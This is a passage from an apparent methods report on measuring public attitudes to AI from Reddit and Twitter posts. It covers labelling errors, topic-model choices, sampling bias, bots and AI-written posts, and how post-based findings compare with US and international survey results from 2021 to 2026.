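q₂ − q₁ = (s + t − 1) × (p₂ − p₁)

Labeling errors that occur at a constant rate make a change look smaller, but they can't create one. With the error rates from the check by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, s + t − 1 is 0.85, so the measured 19-point rise in negative posts about OpenAI would correspond to a true rise of about 22 points.

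Labeling errors can create a false trend if their rate changes over time. If the share of unrelated posts labeled correctly (t) fell from 99% to 98% because people started using new slang, a rare subject's measured share would rise by almost one percentage point without any more posts about it. That is more than half the size of the rise in privacy posts on r/ChatGPT between January 2023 and November 2025.

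Error rates can also differ between groups of people. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) found that language models wrongly associated African American dialect with opposition to Donald Trump, and simple writing with support for marijuana. Nobody has shown the same for posts about AI, but the problem could affect comparisons of teenagers with teachers, or of programmers with artists. Checking the labels on a separate sample from each group would reveal it.

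*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often such errors lead to wrong conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 language models, including GPT-4o, and tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, giving equal weight to cases with and without a real difference. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one, as expected from the formula. The error rate was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where it approached 70%.

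High agreement between people didn't lower this risk. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but a small gap between two communities is still much more likely than a large gap to be an artefact.

### Sentiment and stance in practice

A label can also be right about a post's tone and still mislead readers about the person's opinion. These invented posts show how:

| Post | Tone | Position |
|---|---|---|
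| "Furious. They took away 4o overnight and nothing else comes close." | Negative | For GPT-4o, against its removal |
| "ChatGPT does my whole job now, so I'm off to the beach forever! 😂" | Positive | Unclear, possibly worried about work |
| "Wow, it invented three court cases for me. Truly the future of law." | Positive words, mocking tone | Against using ChatGPT for legal work |

The first post would be hard to label even for Rahimzadeh and colleagues, who asked for sentiment toward the named model. It favours GPT-4o but criticizes OpenAI's decision, and a comparison of companies would count both opinions under OpenAI.

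The second post is hard for people to label too. The writer may be enjoying the free time or making light of a real fear. It can help to ask whether the writer would agree with a given statement, a test based on *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs. It isn't clear from this post whether the writer would agree that "AI will be good for workers", so a labeller using this test would choose "none".

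Sarcasm can cause a post to get the opposite of its correct label. On Chinese social media, people often mock a view by pretending to endorse it, and *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (2026) found that this kind of irony increased models' classification errors. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which labelled Reddit comments about the Israel–Gaza war, also lists sarcasm and implicit criticism among the cases that are hard to label. Its language model reached 87% accuracy, but this was measured against only one person's labels.

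Mohammad and colleagues tested how well perfect sentiment labels would predict stance. For each of the five subjects in their hand-labelled tweets, they chose whichever way of converting tone into stance worked best. The F score over all the tweets was 57 out of 100, lower than the 65 they got by always guessing the most common stance on each subject. When each subject counted equally, sentiment beat guessing by 53 to 40, so tone contains some information about people's positions.

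They also found that opposition is often indirect. About 27% of the tweets opposing a subject did so by expressing an opinion about something else, compared with 5% of the tweets in favour. For example, someone who dislikes image generators may praise a human illustrator. A sentiment tool would label that post positive, and a search for "Midjourney" would miss it.

### What is arbitrary in a topic model

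Topic models have no correct answer to compare with, so researchers have to make several choices that affect the result.

Researchers set the number of topics, either directly or through the program's settings. Baxter and colleagues tried between 5 and 10 and chose 8, because that version scored well on how often a topic's words appear together and how specific they are to that topic. A topic can score well on both measures without representing a distinct concern. Qi and colleagues had 232 topics, and topics are usually smaller when there are that many. A worry's rank therefore depends on how finely researchers divide the subjects, as with privacy in r/ChatGPT.

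Naming the topics also takes judgement. Baxter and colleagues called one topic "ChatGPT as text generator", but of its 20 most typical words, which include "great", "going" and "amazing", only "writing" suggests that name. They named another after ChatGPT's potential to replace health professionals, but "replace" isn't among its top words. It is among the top words of the topic they named after fairness. The researchers read all the tweets in each topic before naming it, which is better than relying on the top words. Still, they reported that 29% of tweets about replacing professionals were negative, and that group of tweets only partly matches its name.

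Many posts fit no topic. In the study by Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 20.6% of posts matched none of the 236 themes, and in one of the Twitter studies the model left out almost half of the tweets. A topic's share therefore depends on whether these posts are counted. If 50 of 1,000 posts are about privacy and the model leaves 500 others without a topic, privacy makes up 5% of all posts but 10% of those with a topic. Qi and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the leftover comments to topics, but doing so makes the topics less uniform.

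The topics also depend partly on chance. The program that Baxter and colleagues used starts by assigning words to topics at random and then improves the assignment step by step, so another run may produce somewhat different topics. Researchers can run the model several times, with different numbers of topics, and report only the subjects that keep appearing. Researchers who want to know how common a particular worry is would do better to define it in advance and label posts for it directly.

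### Using hand-labelled samples to correct the results

The simplest remedy is to have people label a random sample and compare the machine's labels on the same posts. Suppose a machine labels 38% of 600,000 posts negative. In a random sample of 500, people call 32% negative and the machine calls 37% negative. The machine is 5 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 33%:

corrected share = machine's share of all posts + (people's share of the sample − machine's share of the sample)

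Design-based supervised learning, one of the methods Baumann and colleagues tested, extends this idea to regressions. It works even if nobody knows why the machine makes mistakes, as long as the sample is random.

The precision of the corrected estimate depends mostly on the hand labels. If the people and the machine disagreed on 50 of the 500 posts, it would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the hand labels alone. Matching that precision without the machine would take about 1,100 hand labels, so the 600,000 machine labels help about as much as 600 more hand labels would. Baumann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about comparisons between groups. With just 100 human labels and no machine labels, false alarms fell to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and machine labels without a correction.

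Correction reduced false alarms to the intended level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points, because an accurate margin of error is often too wide to detect a small difference.

For a rare subject, a random sample of 500 might contain only five relevant posts. Checking the machine's flagged and rejected posts separately is more efficient. Suppose the machine flags 120 of 10,000 posts as being about privacy, and people read all 120 and find that 72 are. They also read 1,000 of the rejected posts and find two more, which suggests that the machine missed about 20 in total. The estimate is then 92 posts, or 0.9%. It is based on checked posts rather than an assumed error rate, but it is still uncertain, since two finds in 1,000 are compatible with anywhere from 2 to 71 missed posts.

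Researchers should also choose a model and prompt before they see the results. Baumann and colleagues found that, for 94% of the comparisons with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Someone who tries several combinations and reports only the most interesting result could therefore report a difference that doesn't exist.

Finally, a correction depends on whose labels are treated as correct. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen formula to Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, which lowered the share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0% and the share of educational posts from 23.3% to 19.5%. The corrected educational share would have been 12.7% using one annotator's labels as the standard and 24.0% using the other's, so the choice of annotator affected this estimate more than the correction did. Annotators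 could easily disagree in similar ways about posts on AI, for example over whether a joke about unemployment counts as worry, so a study should report the result under each annotator's labels as well as the combined one.

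## Whose posts are counted, and whose are missing?

Most people never post about AI where researchers could find it. Reddit and Twitter users are a minority of adults and are younger on average than the general population, and a small number of accounts can produce most of the posts. People without a firm opinion are especially likely to be missing. Posts are therefore much better evidence of what worries people have than of how common those worries are.

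### From a population to a dataset

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026, 25% said they ever use Reddit and 18% said they ever use X, which was called Twitter until July 2023.

| Group | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 25% | 18% |
| Ages 18–29 | 40% | 31% |
| Ages 65 and over | 6% | 7% |
| Men | 27% | 23% |
| Women | 23% | 14% |
| High school education or less | 12% | 14% |
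| College graduates | 36% | 22% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 20% | 20% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 32% | 19% |

Bluesky is much smaller. Gottfried and Park (2025), in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*, put it at 4% of adults.

Many users only read posts. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, asked respondents to an American survey in 2020 and early 2021 for their Twitter usernames. Of the 15,160 valid accounts, 7,943 (52%) had tweeted at least once, and only 1,338 (9%) had sent a tweet that matched a list of words about COVID-19 vaccines.

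Applying these shares to 1,000 American adults in 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly the numbers shrink:

1. About 180 use X.
2. About 94 have posted something there.
3. About 16 have posted about a subject as big as vaccines were during the pandemic.

The number for AI could be higher or lower, and people who share their account names with researchers may not be typical users.

A study would still miss some of those 16 because their posts don't contain the words it searched for. It would also miss private accounts, although Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* found in 2021 that 89% of accounts were public. Deletion probably removes more, since 21% of the Reddit posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues started with had been deleted.

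These losses probably bias the results, because the people who drop out are unlikely to have the same opinions of AI as those who remain. An illustrator who has lost work to a chatbot has a much stronger reason to post about chatbots than someone who finds them mildly useful.

The people on a platform also change. According to Gottfried and Park, 26% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used X in 2023, but by 2025 the figures were 19% and 24%. The balance of posting on the platform shifted much more, moving nearly 50 percentage points from Democrats towards Republicans in four years, according to Törnberg (2025) in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*. Comparing tweets about AI from 2022 with posts on X from 2026 would therefore partly mean comparing two different groups of writers.

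Törnberg also found that, across platforms, the most partisan users post the most about politics, while casual users are leaving. This probably affects arguments about AI regulation more than it affects tips for writing prompts.

### How a few accounts can reverse the balance

Pew Research Center examined 917 public Twitter accounts of American adults in the summer of 2021. The most active quarter of users wrote 97% of the tweets. The median user in that group posted 65 tweets a month, while the median for everyone else was zero. Nearly half of the active group's tweets were retweets and a third were replies, so a study that includes retweets mostly measures what these people passed on or responded to.

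Suppose 100 people post about ChatGPT in a month:

| Group | People | Posts per person | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Critical, post once | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Critical, post often | 5 | 20 | 100 |

In this example, 60% of the people are favourable, but 69% of the posts (135 of 195) are critical. Koonchanok and colleagues removed the most active 1% of accounts from their tweet dataset. Doing the same here would remove one person and leave 115 critical posts and 60 favourable ones. Averaging each person's posts before calculating the overall split, as Miyazaki and colleagues did, would restore the 60 to 40 balance without dropping anyone.

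Heavy posters distort the result only if their opinions differ from other people's. Pew Research Center (2019) found that the most active 10% of American users wrote 80% of tweets but differed only modestly from the rest in many attitudes. That may not hold for AI, because some of the people who post about it every day sell courses on it and others campaign against it.

The share of posts that come from a few very active users also varies between collections. The r/ChatGPT posts that Dai and colleagues studied came from 89,346 users, or about 1.5 posts each, so a handful of people can't have produced their main trends. The tweets that Fütterer and colleagues collected averaged about three per account. Averages can hide a few very active accounts, though, and comments may be concentrated among fewer users than posts that start a discussion.

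### Why early studies use Twitter and later ones use Reddit

When OpenAI released ChatGPT, academic researchers could apply to download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access, and that spring it introduced a $100 plan that allowed 10,000 tweets a month. At that rate, downloading the 16.7 million tweets in Fütterer and colleagues' collection would take about 139 years. Plans for larger collections cost thousands of dollars a month.

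Reddit also restricted its data in 2023, when it began charging for heavy use of its programming interface and cut off Pushshift, an archive that had copied Reddit's public posts for years. Pushshift later reopened, but only for Reddit's moderators. But researchers still had copies of its files, and volunteers kept publishing newer ones. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used such public files for posts up to December 2025, and Dai and colleagues combined Pushshift data with data from Reddit's own interface.

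This is one reason many studies of ChatGPT's first months use Twitter, while the studies that follow opinion for years use Reddit. The switch in platforms accounts for part of the apparent shift from excitement in the earlier studies to complaints in the later ones. The rise in negative posts about OpenAI is stronger evidence of a worsening mood because all of those posts come from Reddit.

Bluesky lets anyone collect public data. Huynh and colleagues used its interface to download records of who followed whom and posts from January 2025 to August 2026. Data this detailed is now hard to get from X, so researchers have a good reason to study Bluesky even though few people use it. The amount of research on a platform therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much of the public it covers.

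Two studies of the same forum can start with different posts, depending on when the posts were collected. An archive that copies a post within minutes may keep it after its author deletes it, but a researcher who downloads the forum a year later will miss it.

### Bots, promotion and AI-written posts

Sen and colleagues warn that researchers can mistake accounts run by organizations or automated programs for individual people. Cryptocurrency promoters, for example, inflated the positive share of tweets about AI. Reddit posts can also be promotional. AI search tools often draw on them, and according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, companies promote their products on Reddit to influence what these tools recommend. If the product is an AI tool, a sentiment study could count the advertisement as praise from a satisfied customer.

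AI-written text is a separate problem. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, looked for such text in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a program that compares the probability a language model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to altered versions of that text. To avoid false alarms, they examined only texts of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted a text as AI-written only if the program's confidence reached 99%.

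AI-written comments were rare overall, and a small fraction of users often posted most of them. Their monthly share peaked at 8.5% in r/teenagers, 6.3% in r/askscience and 1.3% in r/politics. The share may have been lower in r/politics because people who argue about politics prefer to use their own words.

False alarms matter a lot when shares are this small. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a detector that wrongly flagged 1.7% of human-written Reddit posts in tests. It flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts from the months before ChatGPT, so probably almost none of those posts were AI-written. The flagged share rose after ChatGPT's release but stayed lower than on Medium, a blogging site, or Quora, a question-and-answer site.

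The shares in 2026 seem much higher. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, launched a browser extension in April that checks posts as people scroll past them. PPC Land reports that its first analysis covered 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from users who agreed to share their data. Among posts of more than 250 words, 404 Media gives these approximate shares of AI-written text:

| Platform | AI-written share of long posts |
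|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 41% |
| X | One third |
| Reddit | One tenth |

Short posts were less likely to be AI-written on every platform, as were comments on Reddit. Most opinion studies use mainly short posts or comments, so AI-written text should make up a smaller share of their data.

These figures describe what the extension's users saw, not everything on the platforms. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, thinks the true exposure is higher, because people who install a detector probably mute accounts that post AI text. But they may also follow more accounts about AI, which would raise the figures.

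The detectors themselves vary in accuracy. Pangram estimates that its product wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, used EditLens, a freely available model that Pangram developed with other researchers, on LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words. It classed 23.2% of posts from 2025 and 2026 as AI-generated, but also 6.6% of posts written before ChatGPT. If it finds every AI-written post and its error rate hasn't changed, the correction from the previous section gives:

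(0.232 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.066) = 0.18

About 18% of the recent posts would then be AI-written, and more if the detector misses some.

Detectors classify texts, not accounts, so none of these figures is a share of bots. Someone may use ChatGPT to tidy up a sincere complaint about ChatGPT, and the complaint is still that person's opinion. But AI writing can change whose opinions get the most weight. Among people with at least two posts, Wu and colleagues compared the fifth who used AI most with the fifth who used it least. The heavy users averaged 5.3 posts over nine months, against 3.9 for the light users, and wrote more about work, science and technology. If the same is true of posts about AI, people who are comfortable using it will be overrepresented.

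AI-written posts could also change the sentiment that studies measure. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments used the warm language typical of AI assistants, which a sentiment tool might count as approval. But on LinkedIn, an author's AI-assisted posts were very slightly less positive than the same author's other posts, so whether AI writing raises or lowers measured sentiment probably depends on the platform.

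### What ranking and novelty bring to the surface

Platforms rank posts partly by how likely people are to react to them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), a study of 806 Twitter users, links this kind of ranking to the spread of divisive posts. Just over half of the participants were under 35, compared with a third of Twitter users in a national survey, so the effect may differ for other users.

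Divisive posts don't necessarily do best on every platform. Wu and colleagues found that on LinkedIn, more positive posts got more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts. A fully positive post got about 35% more than a neutral one, holding other features such as length constant. This may be because people on LinkedIn post under their real names, in front of colleagues and possible employers. Posts that asked readers to comment got about 60% more comments, so a busy discussion can reflect a marketing tactic rather than strong feelings.

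Ranking can affect a study even if the researchers download every post, because people reply to what they see. The effect is larger when researchers select popular posts, as Ng and Chow did when they read the 100 most-liked tweets of each peak day. Dai and colleagues gave extra weight to posts with more votes and comments when their program learned which subjects to track. This helps find subjects many users care about, but it could miss a complaint that few people responded to.

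News also affects how much people post about AI. Huynh and colleagues counted weekly Bluesky posts about five families of AI models. Posts about DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT rose after a release or scandal and then fell back, though the rise for Gemini was small. Posts about Claude, however, increased in early 2026, before either of the Claude-related events the researchers tracked, and stayed at a higher level. A study that covers a single month may therefore mostly record reactions to that month's events.

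### Do people post what they would tell a survey?

Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing tweets with survey answers from the same people. They chose 1,372 tweets about Donald Trump, face masks, lockdowns and COVID-19 vaccines, written by 1,129 people. Two of the researchers labelled each tweet's stance without seeing the tweeter's survey answers, and a third settled disagreements.

The largest difference was in neutral opinions. In the survey, 44% of people were counted as neutral on vaccines, including those only "somewhat" likely or unlikely to get one. The labellers almost never confidently recognized such people from their tweets. The researchers suggest that people tend to tweet once they have made up their minds.

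This alone can turn a minority into a large majority. In the survey, 43% supported vaccines and 14% opposed them. If only those two groups tweeted, at equal rates, supporters would make up 75% of the people tweeting:

43 / (43 + 14) = 0.75

Neutral posts about ChatGPT don't solve this problem, because they are poor evidence that people are undecided. But the gap may be smaller for ChatGPT than for vaccines, because people also post casual remarks about products they use.

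Tweets could also suggest the opposite of what people said in the survey. Among people whose tweets seemed to support vaccines, about 30% had opposed them in the survey, excluding neutral answers. The researchers deliberately selected similar numbers of supporters and opponents, so this figure is too high for an ordinary sample. With three supporters for every opponent, as in the survey, it would be about 12%.

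Some of these people had probably changed their minds, as many took the survey before vaccines were available and tweeted after getting one. But time can't explain all the mismatches, because two survey answers from the same person agreed more often than a survey answer and a tweet the same length of time apart. The mismatches also leaned towards liberal positions, and Twitter's users were more left-wing than the public at the time, so people may have been less willing to express an unpopular view on Twitter than in a survey. Someone who likes AI art could feel similar pressure in a forum for illustrators.

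### Can researchers correct for missing people?

The framework by Sen and colleagues helps separate errors a researcher can correct from those much harder to fix. It adapts a standard way of describing errors in surveys, where the researcher draws people from a list, such as a list of addresses. In a study of posts, the platform takes the place of the list, so even a complete download of Reddit leaves out everyone who isn't on Reddit.

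Surveys miss people too. Only 29% responded to the survey behind most of Gottfried and Park's figures. But the researchers knew which households they had invited and could weight the answers by age, gender, education and other characteristics to match the population. Researchers who study posts often can't do this because they know little more than a username.

Even with good information, weighting has limits. Suppose people under 50 make up half of a population but 80% of those who post about AI. Among people who post, 60% of the younger group and 40% of the older group are favourable. The unweighted result is 56% favourable:

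0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

Giving each age group its true weight lowers this to 50%. But if most older people never post, and only 25% of them are favourable, the true figure is closer to 43%:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 25% = 42.5%

Weighting corrected the age balance, but it couldn't reveal that older people who post are different from those who don't.

The framework also includes a warning against treating posts as independent measures of public opinion, which is another reason to group them by author when describing people.

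### What posts can reveal that surveys may miss

The main advantage of posts is that they can reveal opinions researchers didn't think to ask about. A survey about AI in early 2024 would probably have asked about jobs, cheating and misinformation. Few people would have thought to ask about grief over a discontinued chatbot, yet signs of emotional attachment were already growing in r/ChatGPT that year. Dai and colleagues argue that posts are valuable for such early warnings because outsiders have little reliable data on how people use AI products.

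Posts also record reactions as they happen. After Italy banned ChatGPT or OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, survey researchers could only ask people to recall what they had thought before. People who post may want to please their followers, but Sen and colleagues add that they usually don't know researchers are studying them, so they have no reason to please an interviewer.

Social media posts also make small groups easier to study. A group that makes up one in 1,000 adults would include only five or six of the 5,511 people in Pew's 2026 survey, far too few to analyse. A forum can bring together thousands of them, who explain in their own words what happened and why it bothered them.

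Following the same forum over time also avoids some of the problems of estimating what share of the public holds a view. If r/ChatGPT always attracts unusually critical people, criticism there will be more common than among the public, but a rise in criticism can still be informative as long as the forum's membership and people's reasons for posting stay similar. Joseph and colleagues likewise suggest using Twitter to study collective shifts among people who have already made up their minds, and surveys to follow people who are still deciding.

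## Do surveys show the same balance?

Surveys mostly don't show the same balance. American adults already leaned towards worry about AI when ChatGPT came out, while most counts of early tweets leaned positive. Americans' worry then grew during months when tweets about ChatGPT were becoming less negative. By 2025, US polls and Reddit posts about OpenAI both leaned negative, though apparently for different reasons. Part of the gap comes from differences between the people who post and the people polled. Much of the rest is probably because pollsters usually ask about AI in society, while many posts judge a product.

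### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked the same basic question six times since 2021: does "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" make people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited?

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
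| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 31 July – 6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between December 2022 and August 2023. The small movements since then could be chance, because the 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. Earlier samples were larger, with 10,260 people in 2021, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022), and 5,023 in 2025, according to MarketingProfs. The 2021 question was also worded differently, with the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs" and an explanation of what they were. This probably made little difference, because the 2021 and 2022 results are so similar.

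In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys of randomly recruited Americans from 2026. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI, but the margin varied a lot. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned, a ratio of almost six to one. In a Quinnipiac University telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good than harm, a ratio of 1.6 to 1.

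Pew's middle answer, which 37% chose, probably explains much of this difference. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 25 of those 37 points would have to move to the positive side and only 3 to the negative side to match Quinnipiac's result. The questions and dates differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that many people in the middle would lean towards AI if they had to choose.

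Poll results are more consistent on the pace of AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. In February, Pew had found 63% saying too quickly and 2% too slowly, with 16% unsure. But YouGov (2026) asked similar questions about three weeks apart and got 71% and then 65%, so a change of a few points between polls means little.

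The trend is less certain than the overall balance. According to Gallup, attitudes improved for two years before becoming less favorable in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in Gallup's latest survey, nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Responses to Pew's question don't show concern falling and then rising again.

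### Polls and tweets in the first months

Pew's December 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it overlaps with the early tweets.

| Period | Posts | Pew's US survey |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 22% of #ChatGPT tweets negative | 38% more concerned, 15% more excited |
| Summer 2023 | 14% of #ChatGPT tweets negative (June) | 52% more concerned, 10% more excited (August) |
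| 2025 | 46% of Reddit posts about OpenAI negative, 21% positive (late 2025) | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited (June) |

In the first two rows, the tweets and the survey move in opposite directions, so anyone using the tweets to track American opinion in early 2023 would have missed a 14-point rise in concern.

One reason may be that few Americans had tried ChatGPT. In 2023, only 18% said they had ever used it, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). So most of the people who became concerned were probably reacting to what they had heard about AI, while many people tweeting were reacting to what it had just done for them.

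Age also matters, because Twitter's users are younger than the general population. In December 2022, 29% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, compared with 45% of those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. But only 19% of the younger group were more excited than concerned. Young adults leaned towards worry too, so age alone can't explain the positive tweets.

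### Did Reddit and the public sour together?

Between late 2022 and late 2025, the negative share of Reddit posts about OpenAI rose by 19 points. Pew's concerned share rose by 12 points between December 2022 and June 2025. The timing of the two increases differed, which makes it unlikely that Reddit users and the public were responding to the same thing. Concern in Pew's survey had jumped by August 2023. From then to June 2025, it fell by 2 points, while the fitted trend on Reddit rose by about 11 points.

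Young adults' answers fit the Reddit trend better. Their concern rose from 29% in December 2022 to 42% in 2023, dipped to 39% in 2024 and reached 47% in June 2025. The total rise of 18 points is almost the same as on Reddit, which may not be a coincidence, since Reddit's users are also young. But any two series that rise over the same few years will look related, and four surveys are too few to show whether these two rise and fall together.

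The reasons people give are more informative, and they differ between posts and surveys. Complaints in r/ChatGPT were often about updates, errors and ignored instructions. In Pew's surveys, 73% of young adults think AI will lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Posts about Anthropic also became more positive while posts about OpenAI became more negative, which would be odd if both simply reflected the public's view of AI. If Gallup's trend is right, Americans were becoming more positive about AI for much of the time that Reddit users were becoming more negative about OpenAI.

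Some of the shared direction could even come from who uses Reddit, which is more popular with Democrats than with Republicans. Pew Research Center (2022) found that 31% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were more concerned than excited in 2021. By 2026 the order had reversed, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned. A forum that leans Democratic would therefore have looked more hopeful than the country in 2021 and more worried in 2026. Because of both age and party, a forum whose mix of users stayed the same could have become negative faster than the public did.

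### AI in society and chatbots in daily life

Gottfried and colleagues' survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 shows how much depends on the question. The same people answered all of these:

| Subject | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots' effect on their own productivity | 30% | 5% |
| Chatbots' effect on how informed they are | 28% | 5% |
| Chatbots' effect on their own creativity | 21% | 11% |
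| AI's effect on them personally over 20 years | 23% | 31% |
| AI's effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% |

Answers are favourable by six to one in the first row and unfavourable by five to two in the last. The first three rows cover only chatbot users, who made up 49% of adults, and probably miss people who stopped using chatbots because they found them useless. Even so, a large group of Americans finds chatbots helpful, while the public as a whole expects AI to be bad for society. If people who find chatbots helpful tweet about an essay they finished with one, and a pollster asks the whole public about AI's effect on society, the tweets and the poll will differ even if nobody has changed their mind or misreported an opinion.

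This helps explain the early tweets, but it makes the later Reddit posts harder to explain. People were also judging a product in those posts, yet negative posts outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one. The most likely explanation is that helpful answers had become too routine to post about. Someone can say in a survey that ChatGPT makes them more productive and still complain about GPT-5 on Reddit.

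People who use AI a lot tend to have a better opinion of it, but they can still lean negative. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026, 11% of people who didn't use AI gave a positive answer about it and 46% a negative one, though these figures are approximate because the group numbered only 195. Among heavy users, 23% were positive and 34% negative. A sample of enthusiasts therefore wouldn't necessarily produce a positive result if a pollster asked them about AI in general.

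People are also more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. But in a March survey by Quinnipiac University (2026), only 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. A post about losing one's own job is closer to the Quinnipiac question.

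### Worries that people raise only when asked

Survey questions can bring out worries that people seldom post about, and privacy is the clearest example. In February 2026, 71% of adults told Pew that the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to be more secure. About 1% to 3% of posts in r/ChatGPT were about privacy.

These figures are compatible because a survey measures how many people hold a belief, while a count of posts measures how often people choose to write about it. In a forum with 1,000 members, for example, 710 might think AI makes their data less secure. If each member wrote one post a month about whatever was most on their mind, and 26 chose privacy, a survey would give 71% and a count of posts would give 2.6%.

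Open-ended survey questions fall in between. In November 2021, Pew asked people who were more concerned than excited to explain why in their own words. Of these, 16% mentioned privacy, surveillance or hacking. They were part of a group that made up 37% of adults, so the share of all adults was:

0.37 × 0.16 = 0.06

That is 6%, much closer to the share of posts than to 71%. It is a minimum, because Pew didn't ask the 45% who were equally concerned and excited this question. If that group had mentioned privacy at the same rate, the share would be 13%.

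The table makes the same comparison for two other worries. The middle column uses the 2021 answers, and the dates and exact definitions vary between columns.

| Worry | Agree when asked directly | Raised in their own words, 2021 | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 71% | 6% | 2.6% (r/ChatGPT, November 2025) |
| Loss of jobs | 71% | 7% | 0.7% (English tweets on ChatGPT, to January 2023) |
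| AI too powerful or a threat to humanity | 73% | 3% | 1.3% (r/ChatGPT, April 2025) |

The 73% comes from a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Roser cites. It combines the 38% who were very concerned and the 35% who were somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Roser takes it to mean that most Americans believe this risk exists, which seems fair. But the poll doesn't show that three-quarters of Americans often think about extinction.

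The direct questions produce almost the same number for all three worries, so they don't help much in ranking them. In the open-ended answers, people who were more concerned than excited cited jobs most often, followed by privacy and then loss of human connection, at 12%. These answers are better evidence that privacy is a leading worry than anything in the early Reddit comments, although they predate ChatGPT and are about AI in general.

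Agreement can also overstate how much people care. The 71% predicted that their data would become less secure, but Pew's question didn't measure how much that bothered them. A regulator deciding whether people would welcome a privacy law should look at the direct question, but a company trying to predict which change will anger its users would learn more from the posts.

### What respondents think "AI" means

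People answering survey questions about AI may have very different technologies in mind. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked which technology first came to mind. About three in ten named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, 7% images and videos, and 3% search engines. Another 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a technology.

This makes it hard to compare polls with posts about ChatGPT, since most respondents didn't think of chatbots first. It also makes the trend harder to interpret. In 2022, 26% of Americans had heard a lot about AI, compared with 48% in 2026. Pew kept its wording the same from December 2022 onwards, but "AI" may well have meant something different to respondents by the following summer. Some of the jump in concern could come from people judging a different technology rather than the same one more harshly.

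The answers on offer can also affect the results. Pew's main question has no obvious option for someone who hardly cares about AI. They may choose "equally concerned and excited", as may people with strong feelings both ways. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. Pew therefore avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" and often offers "not sure", which up to one in five people choose on some questions.

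Older people are the most likely to say they are unsure. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* found that 29% of those aged 65 and over were unsure how AI would affect them personally, compared with 12% of those under 30. Most people who are unsure would not show up in social media posts.

### Other countries

The American balance isn't typical of the world. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and found excitement and nervousness almost equally common, often in the same people. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and those in Europe and North America more nervous. As in Pew's trend, attitudes shifted mainly between 2022 and 2023 and have changed little since.

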